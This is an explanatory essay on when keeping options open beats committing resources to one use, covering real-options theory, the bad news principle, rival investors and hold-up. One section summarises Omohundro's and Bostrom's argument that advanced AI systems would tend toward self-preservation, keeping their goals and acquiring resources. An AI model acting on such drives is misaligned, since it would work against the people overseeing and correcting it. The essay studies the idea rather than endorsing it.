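# Flexibility versus specialized commitment: when giving up options pays, and what this implies for goal-directed AI

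## What is the difference between keeping options open and committing to one use?

In economics and decision theory, flexibility is the ability to respond when circumstances change. Keeping it usually means giving something up. Money in a current account can buy almost anything but earns almost nothing, while the same money invested in a bottling plant earns more as long as there is demand for the plant's output. Households, firms, governments and even animals face a version of this choice. They can keep resources in a form that serves many purposes, or commit them to one purpose, where they yield more but may never be recovered.

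Lev's (1984) dissertation in agricultural economics, *The Role of Flexibility in the Design, Acquisition, and Use*, gives two everyday examples of keeping options open. A doctor in snowy mountains may buy a four-wheel-drive car to cope with more kinds of weather, and a college freshman may take a general course of study to leave several careers open. Both value flexibility only so far as it helps with some final objective, so Lev treats it as an instrumental goal. Because flexibility has drawbacks, an agent that simply maximized it would usually do badly.

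In *Flexibility and Performance*, Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1991) reviewed the research on manufacturing and found little agreement on how to define flexibility or on its costs and returns. The economist Kala Krishna argued that in general one can define it only relative to the changes that actually occur. The doctor's car, for example, provides flexibility when it snows but not when the price of fuel doubles.

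### Irreversibility, specificity, breadth and reserves

Much of the confusion comes from running together four properties that can occur separately.

An irreversible investment is spending that the investor cannot recover if the decision turns out badly. Economists also call this a sunk cost. A specialized investment puts resources into a form that is worth more in one use and less in every other. Investments are often both, and according to Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, specialization is the usual cause of irreversibility. A steel plant, for example, can only make steel. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but if the owner wants to sell because demand for steel has fallen, the buyer faces the same slump and will pay less for the plant.

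An investment can be hard to reverse even if it isn't specialized. Pindyck notes that office equipment, trucks and computers are useful in almost any industry but resell for well below their purchase price even when new. This is partly because buyers who can't tell good second-hand machines from bad ones offer less to allow for the bad ones (the "lemons" problem). Government controls on moving capital can also trap money in an unspecialized investment, and the costs of hiring, training and firing make spending on new workers partly irreversible. Using specialized equipment can also involve little commitment. A combine harvester does only one job, but a farmer who hires one for the season has sunk only the season's fee.

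Getting the money back is also different from getting the old possibilities back. Lev distinguishes liquidity, the ease of turning a resource back into money, from physical reversibility. An owner who paves over a field might still sell the lot at a good price, but the paving removes most of the land's later uses, such as growing wheat.

Breadth is the range of tasks that an agent or an asset can perform. Lev's examples are a barn that is moderately efficient for several kinds of livestock, from earlier farm economics, and a hospital whose internal layout the staff can alter as demand changes, from the planning literature. Money spent on a broad asset can be just as hard to recover as money spent on a narrow one. Extra breadth often requires a larger initial investment, which Lev says leaves the owner less able to change course by buying and selling. For example, computer-controlled "flexible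 manufacturing systems" link work stations so that one line can make several products, and models of them usually assume that they cost more than a line dedicated to one product. Suarez and colleagues observe that most of these systems are in practice limited to one family of products, so they too are partly irreversible.

Reserves are resources that an agent has not yet spent. The most useful are general-purpose resources, such as money, energy or computing power, which help with many goals. Other reserves, such as a tank of aviation fuel, have very few uses. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) treats holding liquid assets and delaying irreversible investment as two forms of the same behavior, and relates the value of both to how much information the agent expects to receive. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with more information, option value.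 An irreversible investment gives up this value, so the loss should be counted as one of the investment's costs.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's reserves alone whether it is cautious or adventurous. Lev remarks that the most cautious and the most adventurous investors often hold the largest shares of their wealth in liquid form, the cautious to be ready for emergencies and the adventurous to be ready for opportunities.

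The value of keeping options open depends on how good and how likely those options are, as well as how many there are. Lev describes a "robustness index" that the planning researcher Rosenhead developed and applied to a 14-year-old British schoolgirl choosing her subjects. She lists every career she would find acceptable, and each choice of subjects is scored by the fraction of those careers it keeps open. A choice that keeps eight out of ten open scores 0.8. Rosenhead offered the index as an alternative to calculating a best plan. Lev objects that using the index is still such a calculation, because it means tacitly assuming that every acceptable career is equally good and equally likely. If the girl is already fairly sure that she wants to be a doctor, a choice that scores 0.3 and includes medicine may suit her better.

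### Stigler's two plants

An influential early analysis of the trade-off is the economist George Stigler's 1939 article "Production and Distribution in the Short Run". Stigler asked which of two plants a firm should build if its output will vary. *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* (Weiss, 2001) quotes his central observation that a plant certain to produce X units a week will have lower costs at X than a plant designed to be passably efficient anywhere between X/2 and 2X.

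To illustrate the comparison, suppose planned output is 100 units a week, but actual output is sometimes 60 and sometimes 140.

| Weekly output | Specialized plant: cost per unit | Specialized plant: total | Flexible plant: cost per unit | Flexible plant: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 960 | 12 | 720 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 140 | 16 | 2,240 | 12 | 1,680 |

The specialized plant costs 200 less than the flexible one in a week that goes to plan, 240 more in a week at 60, and 560 more in a week at 140. If departures from plan are equally likely up or down, it costs an average of 400 more in the weeks that miss the plan. If p is the share of weeks that go to plan, the specialized plant is cheaper over time when 200p is greater than 400(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds.

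That threshold depends on the direction of the departures. If every departure were a fall to 60, the specialized plant would be cheaper with p above about 0.55. If every departure were a rise to 140, p would have to be above about 0.74, because the high cost per unit would apply to more units. Choosing between the plants therefore requires a probability distribution over output as well as the cost curves. *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (2013) makes this point about Stigler's problem in general. Knowing the average output is not enough. A firm that produces 60 half the time and 140 the other half averages 100, the output the specialized plant was designed for, but it pays 1,600 a week in that plant against 1,200 in the flexible one.

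Stigler measured a plant's flexibility by the shape of its cost curve, with a straighter curve meaning a more flexible plant. Lev reports the measure as the curvature of average cost, while *Decision Flexibility* (2013) gives it as the curvature of total cost. Lev also thinks total cost is the more sensible choice. In the table, going from 60 to 100 units adds only 40 to the specialized plant's total cost, but going from 100 to 140 adds 1,240. Each step adds 480 in the flexible plant, so its total cost curve is straighter.

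The model is simple, and Lev spells out its conditions. The firm knows its future output requirements and must meet them, both plants last equally long, and the firm must pick one plant for the whole period. Lev adds a condition that Stigler left unstated: both plants are cheapest at the same output. Without it, the prediction that wider swings in output favor the flexible plant can fail. If one plant is cheapest at low output and the other at high output, wider swings may favor the plant with the more sharply curved costs.

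Later economists found that the value of flexibility depends on what the firm knows when it decides how much to produce. In Lev's account, William Baumol let future output be uncertain but assumed that the firm would learn the required output before each production decision, and Stigler's result still held. Clement Tisdell made prices uncertain and assumed that the firm would have to set its output before learning the price. More uncertainty then favored the less flexible plant, because a firm that must always plan for the average price produces the same amount every time, and the specialized plant does that more cheaply. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for flexibility only if it is resolved while the firm can still adjust.

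Real firms can also combine different kinds of plant. The Committee on Price Determination's *Costs and the Size of Plants and Firms* (1943) describes electricity companies that met their steady load with hydroelectric plants, which had high fixed costs and low running costs, and covered the peaks with steam plants, which had low fixed costs and high running costs. It distinguishes this flexibility in how much a plant makes from flexibility in *what* it makes, which a firm gets by buying general-purpose machines. Its extreme example of giving up the second kind is Ford's Model T factory, which made large savings by doing so.

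*Decision Flexibility* proves that maximizing expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best probability-weighted result, already accounts for flexibility of Stigler's type, so no special bonus for flexibility is needed. The two-thirds threshold is a small example, since it comes only from comparing expected costs.

### Words for the same choice in other fields

Biologists, investors and students of organizations met versions of this problem separately and developed their own vocabulary for it.

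| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Specialist and generalist | An organism, firm, chip or model that suits a narrow range of conditions or tasks, and one that suits a wide range |
| Quasi-rent | What an asset earns in its present use beyond the least that would keep it there once it exists. A press that earns 100 a year where it stands, and could earn 30 elsewhere, has a quasi-rent of 70 |
| Hold-up | A partner's demand for better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot move elsewhere |
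| Geometric mean growth | The typical growth factor per period when gains and losses multiply over time. A stake that doubles one year and halves the next has a factor of 1, although the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25 |
| Bet-hedging | Accepting a lower average result in return for less variation, which raises long-run growth |
| Exploration and exploitation | Trying uncertain alternatives, and using the best one already known |

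### The question about AI

AI safety researchers came to the subject by asking a different question: what would a very capable AI do if we knew almost nothing about its goals? In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a system with a harmless-looking goal could behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He included drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

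The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and an action such as filing a tax return can serve most people's goals without any urge to do it.

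Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources, because mature technology would make matter, energy, space and time useful for almost any goal and much easier to acquire. But he notes that gathering more may not be worthwhile for an agent with no easy way to expand, and that there may be nothing left to gather if rivals are of similar strength. Later researchers formalized part of this idea by defining power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

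However, achieving a goal requires committing resources to a particular use. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will make none if it only ever collects metal and energy. At some point it has to build wire-bending machines, which have few other uses. Even intelligence can be a resource that an agent stops needing. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, where it attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

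So the choice to commit depends on how much more the specialized form yields, how much of the cost the agent could recover, and when useful information will arrive. It also depends on the agent's horizon, which is the length of time over which it counts results, and its goal certainty, which is how sure it is of what it will want and of which task will serve that goal. An agent can be sure of what it will want without being sure of the task, or the reverse. The owner of Stigler's plant wants low costs this year and next but doesn't know next month's output. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, could be entirely sure of its goal but quite unsure which kind of computer to build for it.

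## When is it better to invest now than to wait?

Real-options theory is the branch of economics that quantifies option value. It treats an opportunity to invest like a call option, a financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. When a firm builds a factory, it exercises its option by paying the price and receiving the asset, and it can no longer reverse the decision.

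The standard example comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, which doubled the amounts in Pindyck's 1990 version. A firm can spend 1,600 to build a factory that starts work at once and makes one unit a year forever, at no running cost. A unit sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change to 300 or 100, with equal odds, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%, and shareholders can spread the risk across other investments, so the firm cares only about the average result.

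If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and expects an average of 200 in each later year. At 10% interest, an endless income of 200 a year starting next year is worth 2,000 today, so the factory is worth 2,200 and the firm gains 600. The firm should therefore build under the net present value rule that business schools usually teach, which is to invest whenever a project is worth at least what it costs.

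Suppose the firm waits a year instead. If the price rises to 300, the factory will be worth 3,300 and the firm will build it, for a gain of 1,700. If the price falls to 100, the factory will be worth only 1,100 and the firm won't build it. An even chance of gaining 1,700 in a year is worth about 773 today.

Waiting is therefore worth about 173 more than building now, so the firm should pay at most that much for the right to decide next year instead of now or never. Pindyck also shows this by counting the lost option as a cost. Building now costs 1,600 in cash plus the option, worth 773, for a total of 2,373, but the factory is worth only 2,200.

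This result holds only if the firm can't undo the investment and can still invest later. If the firm had to build today or never, it would build today. The result doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. Even if the firm removed the risk from building now by selling its future output in advance at a fixed price, building now would still be worth 600 and waiting 773.

If the factory cost less than about 1,283, the firm should build now instead of waiting, because the income lost by waiting would exceed the value of avoiding a mistake. At the original cost, it should also build now if the chance of a price rise were above 88%.

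### How much more than its cost should a project be worth?

Most real uncertainty doesn't disappear after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when to invest if a project's value keeps changing and the opportunity never expires. An earlier version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), uses the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. If the government waits, it can still build the canal later, but it can't restore the ecology after digging, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before it starts.

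Their model assumes that the project's value follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that its percentage changes are random, independent of past changes, and constant in their average and spread. The firm should invest when the value first reaches V*:

V* = [β / (β − 1)] · I

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{ [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² }

Here I is the cost of the investment, which the firm can't recover, and r is the risk-free interest rate. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The payout rate δ is the return that investors require from the project minus the rate at which they expect its value to grow. In the simplest case, δ is the yearly income the firm gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value.

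The number β measures how heavily the firm should discount a gain it will receive only when the project's value reaches a target. If the value today is V and the target is C, a payment of 1 when the value first reaches C is worth (V/C)^β now. A plan to invest at C is therefore worth (C − I) · (V/C)^β. A higher target means a larger gain but a longer wait, and V* is the target that maximizes this product.

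With interest and payout rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the firm should invest only once a project is worth twice its cost. Suppose the project costs 1 and is worth 1 today, so investing now would gain nothing. A plan to invest when its value reaches 2 is worth 0.25, while plans to invest at 1.5 or at 3 are each worth 0.22. Pindyck considers volatility of 20% or 30% a conservative assumption for many projects.

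Putting other values into the formula gives these thresholds:

| Interest rate r | Payout rate δ | Volatility σ | β | V*/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | 2.56 | 1.64 |

The project value at which a firm should invest rises with uncertainty and falls with the income lost by waiting. If the payout rate is zero, the firm loses no income by waiting and should never invest, however valuable the project becomes. If the payout rate is very high, the option to wait is almost worthless and the ordinary net present value rule is nearly right.

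The effect of interest rates on the threshold depends on what else changes. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed and finds that a higher interest rate raises the threshold, because it lowers the present value of a cost the firm will pay later. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's expected growth fixed, so the payout rate rises with the interest rate, and find that the threshold falls. The last two rows of the table show these cases.

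The threshold can be well below twice the cost if the project's value tends to shrink, so a firm with such a project has little reason to wait. McDonald and Siegel calculated thresholds for an interest rate of 2% and volatility of about 14%. If the project's value has no tendency to rise or fall, the firm should again wait until it is twice the cost. If the value tends to shrink by 5% a year, the threshold is 1.20 times the cost, and if it shrinks by 25% a year, 1.04 times.

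The formula also assumes that investors can find traded assets whose prices move exactly with the project's value. Pindyck thinks this is reasonable for commodities such as copper but less so for a completely new product. Henderson studied owners who can hedge only part of the risk and found that both the value of the option and the investment threshold are lower than in the standard formula. Such owners would wait too long if they used that formula.

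### The bad news principle

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke argues that a firm should invest when the cost of delay is greater than the probability that it will regret investing, multiplied by the size of the mistake if it does.

In the factory example, waiting a year loses 200 of income but saves about 145, because 1,600 paid next year is worth only 1,455 today. The net cost of waiting is therefore about 55. If the firm invests now, there is an even chance that the price will fall and leave it with a factory that cost 1,600 but is worth only 1,100. That loss of 500 is about 455 in today's money, and because it has a one-in-two chance of happening, the expected loss is 227. Waiting avoids this loss, so its net benefit is about 173, as before.

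The boom price of 300 does not enter this calculation, because a firm that waits can still build in time for the boom. Raising it to 400 would increase the value of building now from 600 to 1,100 and the value of waiting from 773 to 1,273, leaving the gap unchanged. Lowering the slump price from 100 to 80, however, would reduce the value of building now from 600 to 500 and leave the value of waiting at 773.

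Under Bernanke's (1983) bad news principle, as Maoz (2004) restates it in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, willingness to invest at a given current return depends only on how bad the possible bad news is. Maoz shows that the principle also holds when profits move up and down indefinitely. A government can therefore cap prices without delaying investment, as long as the cap is above the price at which firms would have invested anyway. The cap makes the project less valuable, but it affects only outcomes that had no influence on when firms invest.

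Bernanke also concluded that ranking projects by net present value can mislead a firm about which to start first. A firm may be right to start a project with a small positive value while delaying one with an enormous value, if the second might lead to serious regret and that uncertainty will soon be resolved.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on how much the investor can learn. In another of Bernanke's models, the investor's estimate of the chance of a good result is the share of white marbles in an urn. Each good result adds a white marble and each bad result adds a black one. When the urn holds few marbles, a single result changes the estimate a lot, so the investor commits less. As the urn fills, each new result changes the estimate less, so the investor commits more, even if the share of white marbles stays the same.

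Bernanke adds that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if it is unlikely to be reduced soon, much as uncertain prices gave Tisdell's firm no reason to choose the flexible plant. In Wright's model, from *Firm investment and the term structure of uncertainty*, firms delay investing only if uncertainty is large compared with the expected payoff and its effects last.

Bernanke applied the theory to an economy that imports energy and faces a new cartel of exporters. Firms can turn their resources into equipment that either uses a lot of energy or saves it. All the firms agree that both kinds would earn more than idle resources, but nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Investment can collapse until they find out.

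### What favors committing early?

As the table shows, early investment is more attractive when uncertainty is low and when waiting would mean losing a lot of income. A good resale price also favors it. If the firm could sell the factory next year should the price fall, building now would be at least as good as waiting as long as the factory sold for at least 1,480, or 92.5% of its cost. A sale at 1,480 would lose 120, and an even chance of losing 120 next year is equivalent to losing 55 now, which is what delay costs.

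A specialized factory, such as a steel plant, is unlikely to sell for much in a slump. General-purpose equipment is more likely to sell for a good price, so buying it early can be safer, even for a firm that intends to use it for only one thing.

In a 1996 paper, Andrew Abel, Dixit, Janice Eberly and Pindyck found that an option to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while an option to sell increases it. In the factory example, waiting is attractive partly because the firm can still build next year for 1,600. If it expected the cost to rise above 1,980, it should build now. If it expected the cost to fall to 1,200, the value of waiting would rise from 773 to about 955. *Expandability, reversibility, and optimal capacity choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1998) applies this reasoning to how much capacity a firm should install.

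When an investment is irreversible, a firm has a reason to wait because it may end up with too much capacity, but if expanding later would be expensive, it also has a reason to build early, since it may end up with too little.

Cheap expansion has a different effect if a firm must invest first to get it. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, a business article reposted in 2009, gives research and development as an example. A research project may look like a loss on its own but make other investments possible if the market improves, and firms that ignore this will do too little research.

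Some information is also available only to those who invest. Suppose a pilot plant costs 100 and earns back 60, but only running it reveals whether a full-size plant costing 200 will be worth 400 or nothing. If the odds are even, building the full-size plant without the pilot gains nothing on average. The pilot loses 40 but gives an even chance of gaining 200, so it is worth 60 on average (ignoring interest). Small investments of this kind are a form of exploration, and uncertainty is a reason to make them sooner.

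Long construction times can also favor an early start. Suppose the factory takes a year to build and the firm pays at the beginning. Building now is then worth 400, and waiting a year to decide is worth about 636. Waiting is still better, but the boom price affects the choice, because a firm that waits misses the first year of any boom. If the boom price were above 820, building now would be better. Without the construction lag, waiting would be better at any boom price.

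Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange developed this idea in their 1996 model of investment lags. The firm in their model can also abandon a project, which limits its losses from bad news. Greater uncertainty can then increase the gains the firm would miss by investing late more than the losses it would face by investing early, leading it to invest sooner. In a companion paper on land development, *Urban development with lags* (Bar-Ilan and Strange, 1996), they found that uncertainty deters development less when there are lags.

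Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modeled a company that must meet growing demand, using numbers roughly typical of an electricity company, and compared construction times of one year and eight years. When construction took one year, more uncertainty made the company start later and build larger plants. When it took eight years, uncertainty affected the company's plans much less, and for plausible numbers more uncertainty made it start slightly earlier and build smaller plants.

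Lags don't always have this effect. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. With a short lag, uncertainty reduces investment. With a long enough lag, investment first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. By contrast, Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, describe the conventional result as being that longer lags raise the threshold for investment. They find that this result fails if the project is reversible enough or grows fast enough.

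The timing of the firm's payments also matters. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* covers projects that earn nothing until complete but let the firm adjust its spending as news arrives. Starting such a project commits the firm to much less than the full cost, so it must decide again at each stage whether to keep investing.

A firm may also have to choose between two commitments. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, consider an investor who can build either a small gas plant or a larger, more expensive nuclear plant. The investor should build the gas plant at moderate electricity prices and the nuclear plant at high prices. The two plants are about equally good in a range between those prices, and there the investor should wait, even though either plant would be worth building at once if it were the only choice.

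This means, oddly, that an investor waiting in the middle range may build the gas plant after the price of electricity falls, because the fall settles which plant is better. High enough uncertainty rules out the gas plant altogether unless the investor can later replace it with the nuclear one, in which case it can remain a sensible first step however uncertain prices become.

### How do rivals change the decision?

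The calculations so far assume that the opportunity will still be there next year, which is reasonable if it belongs to one firm. In *Wait and see* (Stokey, 2016), firms put off projects until the government settles a tax rate. They can wait because each project, such as a particular site for a new shop, is open to only one investor.

Waiting is worth less if somebody else might take the opportunity. Building the factory now is worth 600 and waiting is worth 773, so building now is better if the chance of losing the project during the year is more than about 22%. The risk of loss also lowers the threshold in the continuous-time rule. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of the project suddenly becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Where the threshold was twice the cost, a 10% yearly risk reduces it to about 1.46 times the cost.

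A fixed risk doesn't explain why rivals act when they do. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) surveys models in which each firm chooses when to invest, knowing that the others are doing the same. The simplest has two identical firms and one new market. Suppose entry costs 1, the market is worth V to a sole supplier or V/2 to each of two, and β is 2. A firm with exclusive rights would wait until V reached 2.

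With two firms, the second to enter waits until its half is worth 2, when V is 4. The first has the market to itself until then, so each firm plans to enter slightly before the other. This moves the first entry earlier until going first is worth no more than going second, which happens when V is about 1.33. The two firms' positions are then worth about 0.11 each, so the race has destroyed half of the 0.44 that an exclusive right to enter would be worth.

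Adding a rival can delay the first investment. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report a model in which the first of three firms enters later than the first of two, though still earlier than a firm with exclusive rights. The threat of a third entrant makes the second firm enter sooner, so the first firm can expect less time alone in the market and gains less from being first.

In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) studied firms that can keep adding capacity in small amounts and found that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting. With enough competitors, firms invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs. In *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, Novy-Marx (2009) gives the rule for this type of model. A firm with market share s invests when the price reaches P/(1 − s/e), where P is the price at which perfectly competitive firms would invest and e is the price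 elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%).

If the elasticity is 2, a monopolist waits to invest until the price is twice the competitive level. Each of two equal firms waits until the price is 33% above the competitive level, and each of ten equal firms waits until it is about 5% above. A firm delays investing because new output lowers the price of everything it already sells, and this matters less to a firm with a smaller share of the market.

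Even perfectly competitive firms wait to invest until the price is higher than they need to cover their costs. Maoz discusses the economist John Leahy's 1993 finding that a competitive firm should enter at the same price as a firm that ignores its rivals' future entry. Future entrants will hold prices down in good times, which removes the firm's expected profit. But by the bad news principle, good times don't affect when to invest. Firms can therefore still wait for a high price even when competition has reduced the profit from waiting to zero.

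Grenadier's result also assumes that each firm commits at the start to an investment plan that can depend on demand but not on what its rivals do. If a rival builds too much, the firm carries on with its plan even though it will lose money. Novy-Marx reports that Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen criticized the result for this reason and found that firms that can respond to their rivals may behave as if competition were perfect.

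Novy-Marx found that several outcomes are possible when two firms can respond to each other. The firms may invest as in Grenadier's model, or they may share the market like a monopoly and keep the full benefit of waiting. The second outcome is possible if each firm immediately punishes the other for building too early, which requires each to see the other's capacity at all times. The theory therefore doesn't predict a single outcome for a market with a few firms that watch each other closely.

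Investing early may not keep a rival out for long either. In older models, a leader could keep a rival out by building a large plant first. Novy-Marx shows that this result depends on assuming that demand never grows and equipment never wears out. When demand grows or equipment wears out, new opportunities to invest keep appearing, and the smaller firm can build in time to stop the leader from taking them.

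Rivals can even be a reason to wait longer. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe models in which a firm learns about a market by watching another firm enter it. If this information is worth more than being first, each firm waits for the other to enter. Two firms already earning money in a market may also tacitly agree to put off a costly improvement, and high volatility makes this more likely.

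### Do real investors behave this way?

In a 2010 experiment, John List and Michael Haigh tested the bad news principle on students and professional traders. They varied the good and bad outcomes of an investment that participants could make immediately or postpone. The choices broadly matched the theory, in that only the bad outcome influenced them. Participants knew the possible outcomes, which firms rarely do, so the experiment could isolate the principle.

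*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examines Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity. It calculates the value of the option to invest, allowing the best project size to depend on conditions at the time, and compares the theory's predictions with the mines' actual investments. The test rejects the net present value rule, and the options model accounts well for both the size and the timing of investments. Copper is a favorable case for the theory because futures markets give mine owners good price information and a way to hedge.

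Pindyck sees the same pattern among oil companies in the mid-1980s. Oil prices fell, but uncertainty about future prices rose. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, but they spent less on developing them and produced less. The theory predicts this combination, because uncertainty raises both the value of an option and the benefit of waiting to use it.

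Laarni Bulan, Christopher Mayer and Tsuriel Somerville (2009) also tested the effect of rivals, using data on 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, the chance that a developer would start building fell by 13%, about as much as if property prices had fallen by 9%. Where a project had many potential competitors nearby, the uncertainty specific to that project no longer caused delay. This is better evidence for option value than the delay alone, because developers who merely disliked risk would have had no reason to stop delaying when competitors were close.

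The effect is harder to measure across a whole economy, because investment also affects uncertainty. A firm that starts a bold project may make its own share price more volatile. CFO (2013) describes how the researchers Luke Stein and Elizabeth Stone dealt with this problem. They measured each firm's uncertainty from the prices of options on its shares. They then isolated the part that came from changes in oil prices and exchange rates, which are outside firms' control and affect an airline, an oil producer and a retailer very differently. They found that uncertainty reduced capital investment and hiring but increased spending on research and development.

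Nicholas Bloom (2013) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the wider evidence. Uncertainty appears to harm investment and hiring in the short run, and there is some evidence that it encourages innovation in the longer run. Bloom estimated that the 2008 jump in uncertainty may have accounted for about a third of the fall in US output during the Great Recession. Others, including the economist Paul Krugman, blamed weak demand and bad policy and regarded uncertainty as an excuse.

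These economy-wide results support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but they don't show that firms wait until projects are worth twice their cost. Cautious lenders could also cause investment to fall when uncertainty rises. The increase in research spending is harder to explain by lenders' caution, since research is difficult to borrow against. The options theory explains the increase better, because research takes a long time, can reveal things that waiting would not, and gives the firm new options if it succeeds.

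## How does dependence on one partner change the return on specialized investment?

In the calculations so far, a factory's earnings depended on demand and prices. If the factory can serve only one customer, that customer can insist on a lower price once the owner has paid for the building, and the owner may have to accept it. The investment can then lose money even if demand is as expected.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with a printing press. Buying the press costs its owner the equivalent of $4,000 a day over its life, and running it costs another $1,500 a day. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day for printing, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent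 of $1,000 a day.

Before buying the press, the owner would refuse any price below $5,500 a day. Afterwards the $4,000 is sunk, so the owner will keep the press where it is for anything above $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 the press could earn elsewhere. The press therefore has a quasi-rent of $3,000 a day. The first publisher can take up to $2,000 of this by cutting the price it pays almost to $3,500, where the owner would switch to the second publisher. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

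This can happen in a competitive market, where many firms might have offered to install a press and the owner earns no monopoly profit at $5,500. Competition among suppliers protects the publisher before the investment but not the owner afterwards.

The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper can't wait a week for a new printer, so the owner might claim that the press has broken down or become expensive to maintain, and ask for more than $5,500. Even an illegal threat to remove the press could work, because a few days without printing might cost the newspaper more than the higher price.

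### What makes an asset specific to one partner?

Asset specificity is how much more an asset is worth within a particular relationship than outside it. Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* lists six kinds that the economist Oliver Williamson distinguished.

| Kind | What ties the asset to the partner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Its location | A car-body plant next to a customer's assembly plant |
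| Physical | Its design | Dies that stamp body panels for the Ford Mustang |
| Human | Skills or knowledge | A mechanic's knowledge of one factory's unusual machines |
| Dedicated | Capacity that only one customer is large enough to use | An extension built to fill one carmaker's orders |
| Temporal | The need for delivery at a particular time | A press that prints a daily newspaper |
| Brand name | Its connection with one brand | A sign for a fast-food franchise |

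An asset can therefore be specific without being unusual. The dedicated extension might contain ordinary machines that any carmaker could use, but if the customer leaves, there may be nobody else to buy so much output.

Timing matters in the printing industry. When Klein and colleagues wrote, newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could plan ahead and use a printer anywhere in the United States, generally did not. Magazines were in between, usually with long-term arrangements with outside printers.

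### Why does the fear of hold-up reduce investment?

If the publisher takes $2,000 a day from the press owner, the publisher gains what the owner loses. Their combined loss comes earlier, when an owner who expects this invests less in the press.

Suppose a supplier spends k dollars on equipment for one customer, which creates a surplus of 10√k for the two to share. Each extra dollar adds 5/√k to the surplus, so spending more is worthwhile until k reaches 25. The surplus is then 50 and the net gain is 25.

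Now suppose the supplier and customer bargain over the surplus after the supplier has spent the money, and the supplier expects to keep half, a common assumption in theoretical models. The supplier bears the whole cost but keeps only 5√k, so it spends 6.25. The surplus is 25 and the net gain falls to 18.75, of which the supplier gets 6.25 and the customer 12.5. If the supplier spent the full 25, its half of the surplus would only just cover the cost.

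If the customer could commit to paying the supplier 35 for an investment of 25, both would be better off, the supplier by 10 and the customer by 15.

The supplier could instead buy general-purpose equipment that suits many customers. If that would earn it a net 9, the supplier will prefer it to the 6.25 it expects from specializing, even though specializing could have produced 25. Klein and colleagues add that firms may keep spare facilities or larger stocks to strengthen their bargaining position. So a firm can have a reason to pay for flexibility even when it knows what demand will be.

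The loss depends on the share, s, that the supplier expects to keep. The supplier spends 25s², and the net gain is 25(1 − s)² below the maximum. A supplier that normally keeps everything but sees a 10% chance of losing half expects to keep 95% on average, so the loss is only about 0.06. Occasional hold-ups therefore need not reduce investment by much.

### What can the partners do about it?

The customer can remedy this by paying part of the cost. If the customer pays half the cost and receives half the surplus, the supplier maximizes 5√k − k/2 and again spends 25. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, recalls finding such arrangements as a student visiting American businesses in 1931 and 1932. Customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their use, and sometimes owned machines in their suppliers' plants. Cost sharing works best when both sides can see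 what the supplier has spent. Paying for a set of dies is easier than paying for half the effort a worker puts into learning an unusual job.

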